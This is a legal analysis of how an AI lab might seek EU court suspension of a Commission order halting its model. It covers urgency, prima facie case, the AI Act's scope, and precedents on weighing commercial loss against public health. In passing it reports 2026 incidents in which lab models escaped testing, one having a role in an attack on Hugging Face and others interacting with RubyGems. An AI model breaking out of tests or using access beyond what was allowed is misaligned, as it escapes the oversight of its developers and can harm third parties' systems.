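In public procurement, the EU courts sometimes accept serious harm that is not irreparable. The leading case is the CJEU's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court of 23 April 2015*. After the insurance broker Vanbreda lost a contract to insure the EU institutions' buildings, the President of the General Court suspended the award because Vanbreda's legal case was unusually strong, even though its loss was only financial.

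The Vice-President agreed with him in part. The ordinary test made it practically impossible for a losing bidder to get a suspension, which was incompatible with the right to an effective remedy. A bidder with a particularly serious prima facie case therefore has to show only serious harm. This relaxed test applies only until the EU body signs the contract with the winner, provided that the body has respected the ten-day waiting period and the bidder had enough information to act within it. Vanbreda applied 29 days after the signature, so it lost.

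A lab could argue for the same lighter test, because the ordinary test makes suspension practically impossible for any rich company, however unlawful the order. The argument has some force, since the right to an effective remedy protects labs as much as insurance brokers. But the Vice-President took the lighter test from a directive in which the EU legislature specifically balanced the interests of bidders and public buyers. The AI Act has no comparable rules, and the President applied the ordinary test to RT France and ByteDance years after Vanbreda.

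### The lab's likely claims

If the Commission used Article 5(3) to keep a lab's newest model off the EU market, the lab would probably begin its case with its computing bills. It would have reserved thousands of chips to serve European users, and a ban would leave some of them idle. This loss is easy to prove, but it would hardly help show irreparable harm because it can be measured in money. The Commission would add that the lab can use the chips for customers elsewhere or for training.

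A sales ban does not interrupt a training run. If the Commission ordered a pause in training, the lab could normally resume from the last saved copy of the model, since developers save copies at intervals. The harm would then be a delay and some extra computing costs. The lab might have a better claim if, for example, it would lose its reserved chips to another customer on a fixed date and could not find replacements.

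The lab could also argue that staff might leave. A judge could not easily put a monetary value on losing a team that knows how to train a frontier model, which brings this claim closer to the exception for unquantifiable loss. But the lab would struggle to prove that the ban caused the departures, because researchers in San Francisco can keep working during a European sales ban and competitors try to hire them anyway. General statements about morale would fail for the same reason as ByteDance's guesses about user consent. Resignation letters that mention the ban would be better evidence, but the lab would already have lost those people and would have to show that others were about to follow.

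Lost customers are the lab's best ordinary claim, because the market-share exception may apply to them. The lab would have to show that it is losing a large part of its market and that the customers will not return. The second point is harder to prove in AI than in many industries, because a company that reaches a model through a standard interface can often switch to a competitor within days and switch back just as quickly after the ban. The claim becomes much stronger if customers are signing three-year contracts with a competitor or rebuilding their products around its tools. The lab should ask departing customers for written statements about this.

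Frontier labs probably fear losing their technical lead most. ByteDance made a similar argument, that the market would tip while its case ran, and the President rejected it because ByteDance had not shown that anyone would occupy the market irreversibly before judgment. A lab does most of the work behind its lead outside the EU, so it would have to prove that losing European revenue or usage data slowed its next model, and that it could not then catch up. If the ban covered only one model, the Commission could answer that the lab was still collecting revenue and data from its older models.

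The lab could also argue that a ban on safety grounds damages its reputation with customers worldwide. The RT France case suggests that the judge would regard that damage as already done and annulment as the proper remedy. The lab would need evidence that a suspension would prevent further damage, for example by showing that a bank or ministry had put a contract on hold until the court ruled.

### A large lab and a small developer

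A threat to the company's survival is the clearest exception, and whether a ban poses one depends heavily on the company's size. The invented figures below illustrate the calculation a judge would expect to see, using two companies that were already losing money before the ban.

| | Large frontier lab | Small European developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | €40 billion | €30 million |
| Share of revenue from the EU | 20% | 80% |
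| Revenue lost each month under a ban | €667 million | €2 million |
| Monthly costs | €4 billion | €3 million |
| Cash in the bank | €30 billion | €12 million |
| Cash lasts, without a ban | 45 months | 24 months |
| Cash lasts, under a ban | 22.5 months | 4.8 months |

The large lab loses €8 billion a year and still has enough cash to outlast an average General Court case of 18.9 months. It could also spend less or raise more money. A lab with tens of billions in revenue could in principle be at risk of bankruptcy if it had borrowed heavily and promised even more to data-centre owners. It would then have to tell the court, and probably its investors, that a European ban might bankrupt it, and few labs would want to say so in writing.

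The small developer would run out of money before even an expedited judgment. If it could show that it had no rich parent company, that its investors and banks had refused to help and that it could not cut its costs enough, it would have a good chance of proving urgency. But it is less likely to receive a halt order. The Commission sent its questions about loss of control to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies least able to argue that a halt would threaten their survival.

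### Can the lab use the Commission's own words?

The large lab's best reply draws on a Commission decision against Meta. In October 2025 Meta barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface. In March 2026 it let them back in for a fee, which the Commission thought had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the measures can last up to three years and that the Commission published the full text in October.

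The Commission could only make this order if serious and irreparable harm was likely. According to a briefing on Mondaq, it thought so because the market for AI assistants is still forming, and the companies that reach users early also collect their data. If rivals lost an important route to users, Meta's position could strengthen so much that a decision years later would not restore competition. The briefing adds that, since an earlier case against the chipmaker Broadcom, the Commission has also counted harm that builds up gradually.

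A lab could cite all of this before the EU courts in Luxembourg. If losing access to WhatsApp can do lasting damage to an AI company, losing access to the whole European market should do at least as much. The Commission said in June that early losses may be permanent, so it would find it awkward to argue that customers will wait for the lab.

The reply is good, but the finding may not carry over, because the Commission was protecting competition and the lab has to prove harm to itself. Consumers have less choice when competitors disappear from a market, and no payment to one company can restore that choice. If one lab is banned, its customers can move to other labs, competition may remain just as strong, and the lab can sue for its losses. The Commission was also worried about smaller firms and newcomers facing a dominant company, so a small developer could use its reasoning much more easily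 than a lab that already leads the market.

The General Court does not have to follow the Commission's finding either, and Meta has said it will challenge the WhatsApp decision. If the judges reject the finding, the lab can no longer rely on its best quotation. The lab should therefore use the decision mainly as evidence of how AI markets behave, and support it with its own data on how many users return after switching to another assistant.

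A precedent available to Meta's lawyers might help the lab more. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, and according to Mondaq, the court suspended them within a few months. An Article 5(3) order is also an interim measure. But IMS Health won partly because the court had serious doubts about the Commission's legal assessment, so a lab seeking the same result would have to raise similar doubts about the halt order.

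## How strong must the lab's legal case be?

Even a lab that proves urgency will lose unless it also has a prima facie case. Most applicants find this condition easier to meet because it depends more on legal argument than on proof of future losses.

### A low threshold

In the EU courts, at least one of the lab's arguments must appear, at first sight, "not without reasonable substance". An argument meets this test if it raises a significant legal or factual dispute with no obvious resolution, which the court must therefore examine in depth in the main action. The judge does not have to think that the lab will probably win.

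The earlier Facebook and Amazon cases show how low the threshold is. Facebook met it in 2020 for its sensitive documents but lost the main action almost three years later. In March 2024, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice accepted that Amazon's arguments about business freedom and privacy were serious, although the same order ended the suspension Amazon had been granted. The General Court dismissed Amazon's main action in November 2025.

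A lab can build a prima facie case from legal texts in a few days, but to prove urgency it needs evidence of what its customers and finances will look like months later. The judge may consider the conditions in any order, and often rejects an application for lack of urgency without discussing the legal arguments.

A lab should still aim well above the minimum. The judge can take the strength of the legal case into account when assessing urgency and balancing the interests, and would probably want more than a merely arguable point before allowing a possibly dangerous model back on sale. But outside public procurement, even an excellent legal case does not make up for a lack of urgency.

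### Arguing that the model is safe

The argument most labs would want to make, that their model is not dangerous, is hard to win. The EU courts decide questions of law for themselves and check whether the Commission got its facts right. But if a decision depends on a complex technical assessment, they do not replace the Commission's assessment with their own. They check that the Commission followed the procedure, gave reasons, did not misuse its powers and made no *manifest error*, meaning a mistake serious enough to make its assessment implausible.

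Suppose the Commission's experts conclude that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, but the lab's own tests suggest it cannot. The judges will not decide which experts are right, because two competent teams can reasonably disagree. The lab would have a stronger case if it showed that the Commission's experts tested an outdated version or overlooked a safeguard that every European customer gets.

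Companies have won this way. In *Bilbaína de Alquitranes* (2017), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a decision that classified coal-tar pitch as toxic to aquatic life. The Commission had added up the hazards of the pitch's components but ignored that the pitch barely dissolves in water.

This deference also depends on how the Commission reached its decision. *Technische Universität München* (1991) concerned a university that had to pay customs duty on an electron microscope. The Court of Justice held that an institution with this much discretion must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. It struck down the Commission's decision, partly because the experts the Commission relied on lacked the necessary technical knowledge. A lab could ask who at the AI Office had assessed its model and what they knew about such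 models.

An order under Article 5(3) would be especially hard to challenge on the facts. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, and the judge would make only a preliminary assessment of whether that finding was manifestly wrong. The lab's better arguments are therefore about the law, where the court owes the Commission no deference.

### Does the AI Act cover a model before its release?

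Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider releases it. Recital 25 confirms that the exclusion covers research aimed at a product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission can issue an Article 5(3) order only if it finds an infringement of the Act, so a lab could argue that an accident during testing cannot justify such an order.

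The point matters because of the 2026 incidents. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

A Commission official took the opposite view in October. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, quotes the unnamed official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The site adds that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market.

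The lab could reply that Article 2(8) has no exception for escapes. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and when an agent breaks out of a test, nobody has supplied it. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), points to a similar idea in EU product liability law, where manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. But Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the accident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

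The Commission has other replies, some of them better than the official's:

- **The model's whole life:** The Commission told Soares's outlet that a provider's duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes the same position. Article 52 of the Act supports it to some extent, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* reach the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends.
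- **Internal use:** Under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that this can include systems that only the provider's staff use.
- **Real-world testing:** The last sentence of Article 2(8) takes testing in real-world conditions out of the exclusion. This is the weakest reply, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an escape.

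The lab can also answer the lifecycle argument with Recital 97, which provides that the duties apply once a model is on the market. Pistillo distinguishes between whether the Act covers a model and what the provider of a covered model must do before releasing it. On that reading, the lab must manage risks throughout development if it later releases the model, but the Act may not cover a model that is never released.

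The argument about internal use is harder to answer. A lab could point out that a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union", which would leave out agents running in California. Pistillo responds that the Act also applies where a system's output is used in the EU, for example by the lab's European staff. Recital 97, also extracted on the Future of Life Institute's site, exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab whose agent has broken into someone else's servers would struggle to use that exemption.

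Calling the model a scientific experiment would probably not help either. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets that phrase using the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of the substance a year. His AI examples include models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the failure, but a prototype of the lab's next product would not qualify.

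Gori told Soares that experts have not clearly agreed how the AI Office can use its powers against a model that its developer is still testing. This lack of clear agreement is close to the definition of a prima facie case, so a judge would probably accept the lab's argument as serious.

But winning on this point may achieve little. If the halted model is already on sale in Europe, the exclusion no longer protects it. If the model is unreleased, a suspension would let the lab release it, but the Act would then apply and the Commission could issue a new order. The argument works best against an order to pause training or testing, or against a sales ban that relies entirely on an accident with a different, unreleased model.

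In the second case, the Commission could look for another infringement. Soares reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service. A missing report is easier to prove than a failure to control risk, but it would not by itself show the urgent risk of serious damage that Article 5(3) requires.

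### Can a procedural regulation create a power to halt?

The lab's strongest argument may be that the Commission gave itself a power the EU legislature never granted. Regulation 2026/1755 is an *implementing act*, a set of rules the Commission adopts to apply a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council. Such an act can fill in details but may not add to the law or change it.

The European Commission cites "in particular" Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act as the legal basis for the regulation. Article 92(6) covers how to carry out evaluations, and Article 101(6) covers detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim measures, and none of the regulation's six recitals explains why the Commission needs them. Article 5(3) of the regulation also applies only before fine proceedings open, so it is hard to call it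 an arrangement for those proceedings.

Other EU laws contain similar powers, but there the legislature wrote them into the law itself.

| Power | Who created it | When the Commission can use it | Risk required | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law (Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003) | Council | In urgent cases | Serious and irreparable damage to competition | A specified period, renewable |
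| Digital Services Act (Article 70) | Parliament and Council | During proceedings that may lead to a finding of non-compliance | Serious damage to users | A specified period, renewable |
| Digital Markets Act (Article 24) | Parliament and Council | During proceedings that may lead to a finding of non-compliance | Serious and irreparable damage to business users or end users | A specified period, renewable |
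| Regulation 2026/1755 (Article 5(3)) | Commission | Before fine proceedings open | Serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the AI Act | No limit stated |

The lab would argue that the legislature knew how to grant an interim power and chose not to in the AI Act. It could also cite *Parliament v Council* (2012), in which the Court of Justice annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted under the Schengen Borders Code. The rules let border guards stop ships and detain people. The Court held that the legislature had to be involved in authorising such serious interference with fundamental rights. Banning a company's main product is a milder interference than detaining people, but the same principle could apply.

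The Commission's best reply comes from *Camera Care* (1980). The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures either, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because its final decision might otherwise come too late to have any effect. The Commission could similarly argue that a power to recall an AI model is of little use if the damage happens while officials are still evaluating the model.

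This reply is serious but has two weaknesses. First, the Commission already has Article 93, so it would have to explain why it needs an implied power. Second, in *Ford* (1984), the Court annulled an interim order that went further than anything the Commission could have ordered in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 can only end in a fine, so the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 to justify a sales ban, and it did not name that article as a legal basis for the regulation.

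Legal commentary has not yet questioned the legal basis of the interim power in the March 2026 draft. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), PPC Land (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* only describe the power. PPC Land does report that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained about judicial protection, but the complaint concerned the terms on which the Commission gets access to models. The challenge to Article 5(3) therefore rests on the legal texts and older cases, and no court has tested it.

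The lab could no longer challenge the regulation directly, because the time limit ran out in mid-October 2026. It could instead use a *plea of illegality* under Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The lab would sue to annul the halt order and argue in that case that the court should not apply Article 5(3) because it is unlawful. If the court agreed, the order would lose its legal basis and the court would annul it. The regulation would formally remain in force, but the Commission could hardly use Article 5(3) again.

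The Commission might object that the lab should have challenged Article 5(3) earlier. The EU courts sometimes reject a late challenge from a party that could clearly have brought a direct action in time. This objection would probably fail, because Article 5(3) had no effect on any particular lab until the Commission used it.

At the interim stage, the judge would only have to decide whether the doubt about Article 5(3)'s validity is serious. The argument requires no expert evidence, and the judge could accept it without taking a position on whether the model is safe.

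### No hearing and no end date

The 21-day period for answering preliminary findings does not help a lab under an interim order, because no such findings exist at that stage. The Commission extended the period from the 14 days in the March draft before it adopted the regulation, but it did not include a right to a hearing in Article 5(3).

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. The courts apply this right even if the relevant law does not mention it. Article 94 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also gives a lab the ten working days to comment provided by the market surveillance rules, unless the matter is too urgent.

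The Commission would therefore defend the gap in Article 5(3) by arguing that other rules fill it. That is a good defence of the regulation, but the lab could still challenge how officials handled its case. If they spent days preparing the order without telling the lab, they would struggle to explain why they could not at least have arranged a call.

The RT France judgment is the main obstacle to a lab's argument that it should have been heard before the halt. The General Court held in July 2022 that the Council did not have to hear the broadcaster before banning it, because the ban was urgent in the first days of the war in Ukraine. It added that a hearing would not have changed the outcome. An AI agent attacking hospitals would probably justify the same haste.

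The Commission has been sending the labs questions since August. If it imposed a ban after months of such letters, it could hardly claim that it had no time to hear them. It might argue that the labs gave their side in their replies, but those replies answered general questions about security, and the lab would have had no chance to comment on the proposed ban or suggest a milder measure.

The lab must also explain what it would have said at a hearing, because the court normally annuls a decision for lack of a hearing only if one might have changed the result. A lab that could have shown it had already withdrawn the dangerous version would have a much better case than one that only complains about the procedure.

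The lab could also challenge the order's lack of a time limit. In *Camera Care*, the Court required interim measures to be temporary and no broader than the situation required. An order without an end date looks more like a final ban based on a preliminary assessment. The Commission could avoid this criticism by setting a time limit in the order, such as 60 days.

Both defects are easy to understand, and a judge can check them quickly. But the Commission can repair them just as quickly by hearing the lab and issuing a new order with a time limit, so a suspension on these grounds might last only a few weeks.

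### Would a milder order have worked?

Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. The EU can limit that freedom by law, but the limit must be proportionate. It must be suitable for its purpose and go no further than necessary, and its burden must not be excessive compared with its benefit.

Companies rarely defeat an EU measure by relying on business freedom alone, because the Court of Justice lets public authorities restrict that freedom in many ways. When the Commission has to make complex technical choices, the courts usually intervene only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. The lab would therefore have to identify a specific alternative that would have protected the public just as well, rather than only argue that a ban is expensive.

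Suppose a model breaks into computers when it has unrestricted internet access. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its provider has fixed the safety problem. A lab could offer to accept that restriction and ask why the Commission also had to ban offline uses such as translating documents. The Commission would reply that it cannot easily check whether the lab keeps its promise, especially if the model runs on American servers. In response, the lab could give officials or an independent auditor access to the relevant logs.

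The lab could also question whether the ban is suitable. If the accident happened during testing in California, a European sales ban would not prevent a repeat. This argument is strong if the Commission's only aim is to make testing safer. It is much weaker if the Commission says the accident revealed a dangerous ability that customers could misuse, because a sales ban would directly reduce that risk. The precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before they are certain of a danger, would also help the Commission.

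Pandit also warns that a provider can claim to have fixed a problem, or shut down one model and use another. A judge might therefore be sceptical of a lab that promises to behave better. Test results from outside experts would be more persuasive.

Proportionality has a practical advantage over the other arguments because it can lead naturally to a partial suspension, in which the judge restores the harmless uses but keeps the ban on the dangerous function. A cautious judge may prefer that to suspending the whole order.

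### Ranking the arguments

The ranking below assumes the most likely kind of order, an Article 5(3) ban on a model already on sale in Europe. If the order instead stopped training or testing, the scope argument would rank first, because the lab could rely directly on Article 2(8).

| Rank | Argument | Value before the main judgment | What the Commission could do after losing on this point |
|---|---|---|---|
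| 1 | The Commission had no power to create Article 5(3) | High: a question of law that does not depend on the model's risk | Use Article 93 instead |
| 2 | The lab had no hearing, or the order has no end date | High if the lab got no warning, low in a sudden emergency | Hear the lab and issue a new order |
| 3 | A milder measure would have worked | Medium: depends on evidence but supports partial relief | Narrow the order |
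| 4 | The Act does not cover the conduct | Low, unless the order relies only on an unreleased model | Rely on an infringement involving the released model |
| 5 | The Commission misjudged the risk | Low, unless the mistake is obvious | Repeat the tests |

If the Commission uses Article 93 instead of Article 5(3), the lab loses its first argument and would rely mainly on proportionality, arguing that the Commission went straight to a ban when a milder measure was available. But the judge would then have to look more closely at how dangerous the model is.

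## How do EU judges weigh commercial loss against a risk to the public?

A lab with serious legal arguments and proof of irreparable harm can still be refused a suspension, because the judge also weighs the lab's interest in a suspension against the public's interest in keeping the halt order in force. When the public interest was health, judges have usually given it more weight.

### Which harm could a later judgment undo?

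The European Court of Justice's *United Kingdom v Commission* (1996), an order about a ban on British beef exports, reduces the comparison to two questions:

- If the judge leaves the challenged order in force and the court later annuls it, could the annulment reverse what happened in the meantime?
- If the judge suspends the order and the court later upholds it, could the order still achieve its purpose?

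An annulment would reverse much of the harm to a lab under a sales ban. The lab could sell again, though it would not recover the lost months and might have lost some customers. The answer to the second question depends on the danger. If the lab failed to file a document, it can file it a year later with little loss to the public. If the Commission fears that customers could use the model to make a pathogen, a judgment in its favour a year later would not help people who fell ill while the ban was suspended.

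Short orders are difficult whether the judge grants or refuses interim relief. Suppose the Commission bans a model for 60 days. If the judge suspends the ban for the full period, the Commission gains almost nothing by winning the main action, and the judges in the beef case warned that interim relief must not neutralise the final judgment in advance. If the judge refuses, the lab serves the full 60 days, and a later annulment cannot restore the lost time.

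Judges can also consider the interests of people outside the case. In *Bactria*, a case brought by a German hygiene company, the Court of First Instance (the General Court's name until 2009) considered the public interest in applying legislation and the interests of third parties whom a suspension would directly affect. When the judge weighs these interests, a lab might therefore mention the hospitals that rely on its model, even though harm to them does not count as harm to the lab when the judge assesses urgency. The Commission would mention the people the model could hurt.

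### Beef and antibiotics

On 20 March 1996 an independent committee advising the British government announced ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. It had no direct evidence of a link with "mad cow disease" (BSE), but considered exposure to BSE the most likely explanation. A week later the Commission banned Britain from exporting cattle, beef and many products made from them to any country.

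The United Kingdom applied for suspension on 24 May. It had exported cattle and beef products worth more than 840 million ecus (the euro's forerunner) in 1995, and it estimated that the loss could exceed 1.2 billion a year. It also said that the BSE crisis put about 55,000 jobs at immediate risk, many of them because of the ban. Thirteen judges heard the application and refused it on 12 July, 49 days after filing.

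The judges accepted that the damage was severe and might be partly irreparable, but doubted that the ban had caused it. Demand had already fallen after the committee's announcement, and other countries had closed their borders before the Commission acted. Even if Britain had proved its loss, the judges would have refused relief. They wrote that "there can be no hesitation", because the disease had no cure and killed patients within months of diagnosis.

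Scientific uncertainty did not help Britain. The EU's veterinary committee had concluded in March that the available data could not prove that BSE passes to humans. The judges found it enough that scientists now regarded transmission to humans as the most likely explanation, when it had previously been only a theory. They also pointed out that the British government had taken the announcement seriously and acted on it at once. The same reasoning could hurt AI companies, because a lab that has publicly called its own model dangerous will struggle to convince a judge that the Commission is exaggerating the risk.

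The evidence was thinner in the next two cases. In December 1998 the Council withdrew its authorisation for four antibiotics that farmers gave livestock to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to related human medicines and pass to people. Pfizer was the only producer of one of the antibiotics, virginiamycin, which it made at a factory in Belgium. Alpharma sold another, bacitracin zinc, and had a plant in Oslo.

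On 30 June 1999, the day before the deadline for the ban to take effect, the President of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend it for either company. According to the European Court of Justice's *Economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health* (1999), he accepted that the dispute over when authorities may act as a precaution needed to be examined thoroughly. But he found that neither company had shown that its factory would close or that it would permanently lose its market share. Both could still sell outside the EU, and the Council had to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000.

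He could say only that it was "not impossible" for resistant bacteria to pass from animals to humans. But the consequences would be very serious, so he put health before the companies' sales. The court later rejected all of Pfizer's claims in the main action, according to a summary by the United Nations' environment programme (UNEP, 2002).

### The precautionary principle

Both outcomes reflect the *precautionary principle*, which the Court of Justice explained in its final judgment on British beef in 1998. When it is uncertain whether a health risk exists or how large it is, the institutions may act without waiting until the danger becomes fully apparent.

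In the final Pfizer judgment of 2002, the Court of First Instance held that the precautionary principle does not allow an authority to rely on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The authority needs a risk assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, and the measure must be proportionate. An authority also cannot demand zero risk, because no product would pass that test.

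The precautionary principle weakens an application for interim relief in two ways. First, it makes a prima facie case harder to establish, because a decision is not unlawful merely because scientists might later prove it mistaken. Second, when the judge weighs the competing interests, doubt about the danger favours the authority.

No court has applied the principle to the risks of a frontier model. The courts developed it for health, safety and the environment, so it would easily cover an order about pathogens or attacks on hospital computers. An order about election manipulation would be further from the precedents, and a lab could argue that the Commission needs firmer evidence to justify it.

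### Slimming drugs and a fungicide

In a few cases, companies have won a suspension even though the Commission cited a risk to health. Artegodan, a German company, had only one authorised product, a slimming drug containing amfepramone. In 1996 the Commission had let such drugs stay on the market, provided that patients took them for no more than three months and were supervised by a doctor experienced in treating obesity. In March 2000 it ordered the member states to withdraw the drugs.

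The President of the Court of First Instance provisionally suspended the withdrawal 12 days after Artegodan applied, and on 28 June 2000 he suspended it until judgment. The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH* (2002) quotes his reasons. He agreed that health comes before money, but said the Commission could not settle the matter just by invoking health. It had relied on the same data in 1996 and 2000 and reached opposite conclusions, so it had to show why the old restrictions were no longer enough, which it had not done. He also considered the risks slight and, since the Commission had known about them for years, saw no urgent need to withdraw the drugs.

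In October 2000 he granted eight more suspensions to other makers of slimming drugs. The Commission appealed against those eight but not Artegodan's, and the President of the Court of Justice set all eight aside on 11 April 2001. In his view, the first judge had overlooked the Commission's main reason for the change, which was that experts now thought the drugs barely worked. A patient may reasonably accept side effects from an effective medicine, but not from a useless one. The drugs' side effects included psychosis, depression and convulsions, which a later judgment could not undo.

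He added that in a highly regulated industry where authorities may have to intervene quickly, companies must protect themselves against the cost of an intervention. The drug companies had had fair warning from the restrictions of 1996. One applicant earned nearly two-thirds of its turnover from an amfepramone drug and might not have survived the withdrawal, but it lost as well. The Commission could similarly argue against AI companies that every frontier lab has known since the AI Act became law in 2024 that the Commission would be able to order a recall.

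Artegodan kept its suspension for a while because the Commission had not appealed. The Commission said this left Artegodan as the only company allowed to sell amfepramone in Europe. It asked for the suspension to end, and the Court of Justice agreed in February 2002, about 22 months after the provisional order.

Artegodan and the other companies won nine months later, on 26 November 2002, when the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals. It held that the Commission had no power to order them and that, in any case, a change in scientific criteria did not justify withdrawal without new data. The Commission appealed and asked for the annulment to be suspended pending the appeal. The European Court of Justice refused that request for lack of urgency in *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others* (2003), and the Commission lost the appeal in July 2003. Artegodan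 later sued for damages but was awarded none.

A lab's best legal argument against an Article 5(3) order is the one the slimming-drug companies made, that the Commission lacked the power to act. The companies were right but still lost their interim suspensions. A judge choosing between a probable legal error and a possible danger to patients may well let the error stand until the final judgment.

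Du Pont was more successful in July 2007 with flusilazole, a fungicide. The Commission had approved it for 18 months instead of the usual ten years, and only for certain crops. AgriBusiness Global's *EU* reports that the court suspended both limits after Du Pont complained that the EU had given no valid reasons for them. The General Court's judgment in the main action, *Du Pont de Nemours (France) SAS and Others v European Commission* (2013), came almost six years later, so Du Pont could benefit from the suspension for far longer than the original 18 months.

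The slimming pills and the fungicide had both been in use for years, and the Commission had itself accepted them under restrictions. It could not easily argue that selling the pills for a few more years, or spraying a few more crops with a fungicide it had just approved, would be disastrous.

Even so, Du Pont's success was unusual. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, records that the same court refused the company interim relief in March 2008, after the Commission left another of its pesticides off the approved list. Cheminova, FMC and Dow also failed because they had not shown serious and irreparable damage, according to a European Court of Justice press release.

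### Amazon

Amazon met the first two conditions but lost on the third, even though no lives were at stake. In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online shop a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Amazon asked the General Court to suspend two of the resulting duties. One was to offer shoppers recommendations that did not depend on profiling. The other was to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its site, showing who had paid for each one, when it ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached.

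The President of the General Court left the duty about recommendations in force because Amazon had not proved that complying would cause it serious and irreparable harm. He suspended the duty to publish the archive, but Amazon still had to compile it.

The Commission appealed, with the support of the European Parliament and the Council. In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside because of a procedural mistake. The first judge had asked Amazon to explain why the information was confidential and had relied on its answer, but had refused to let the Commission respond. The Vice-President then decided the application himself.

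The Vice-President found a prima facie case, because Amazon's claim that the archive violated its rights to privacy and business freedom raised new and complex questions. He also found urgency, because the archive would reveal commercial secrets and, as in the Pilkington case, nobody could calculate the loss, which depended on who read them. DSA Observatory's *An early win for the transparency measures of the DSA* (2024) calls this the "loss of control" problem. He did not accept lost market share as a ground for urgency, because Amazon's expert had predicted that sellers who left might not come back but had not assessed how likely that was.

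Amazon had therefore shown that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm. The Vice-President replied that this could not settle the matter, because the point of the third condition is to decide whether other interests justify letting that harm happen. He gave several reasons for putting the public interest first:

- **Value of an annulment:** Amazon would have to update the archive constantly, so an annulment would still let it keep its new advertising campaigns private.
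- **Size of the harm:** Amazon's survival and long-term development were not in danger, and advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue.
- **Delay to the law:** A suspension could postpone the full effect of the DSA by several years and let risks to people's fundamental rights persist.
- **Competitors:** Other very large platforms would have to publish their archives while Amazon did not.

The Commission had not claimed that a suspension would permanently prevent the DSA from achieving its aims. If the judge had looked only at which harm was reversible, Amazon would have had a good chance of winning one. But he gave more weight to the importance of the law and to the legislature's view that large platforms pose special risks. He did not ask for proof that Amazon's own advertisements were dangerous.

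The Commission would cite this order against any lab. The AI Act is also a central part of EU digital policy and puts extra duties on the largest players. A lab that got a suspension would be selling a model under lighter rules than its competitors face. But the lab can point out that Amazon's shop stayed open throughout. A sales ban does far more damage than a duty to publish advertisements, and if the Commission imposed a ban only because of missing paperwork, the judge would have good reason to treat the lab better than Amazon.

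### An incident or a forecast?

A halt order could be based on a documented incident or a prediction of harm. If a model on sale in Europe had already helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, the case would resemble the beef case, and a judge would almost certainly refuse to suspend the order unless outside tests showed that the lab had fixed the fault.

The Commission would find it harder to rely on the incidents of summer 2026, because they happened during testing and partly involved an unreleased model. To ban a model already on sale in response, it would have to infer that this model could do the same. An inference can be enough, as it was for the link between BSE and the human disease, but in that case an independent scientific committee had made it. The Commission would have a much stronger case if its scientific panel said in writing that the released model has the same dangerous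 ability.

The Commission could still win with a forecast. The companies lost even though nobody had shown in 1999 that feeding antibiotics to pigs had made human medicines fail. If testers have watched a model guide a novice through most of the steps to a pathogen, the Commission has data about the product it wants to ban. But if it relies on a trend line that predicts dangerous abilities in next year's models, the lab can call that conjecture and argue that a danger expected next year is hardly the urgent risk that Article 5(3) requires.

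Labs will want to use Artegodan's argument that the Commission had already tolerated the product. That argument works best for an older model that Europeans have used for a year without serious incidents. A lab's newest model has no such record, and it is also the model the lab most wants to sell and the Commission is most likely to ban.

The slimming-drug appeals may help labs in one respect, because the President of the Court of Justice took the drugs' small benefit into account when he judged their risks. A lab could ask a judge to do the same for a frontier model, which is useful to millions of people. The President was applying medicines law, which requires this comparison, and the AI Act has no equivalent rule for banning a model. But a judge who is already comparing interests would find it hard to ignore the model's benefit to the public.

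| Basis of the order | Closest precedent | The lab's chance of winning the balance |
|---|---|---|
| The banned model has already caused serious harm | Beef | Very poor |
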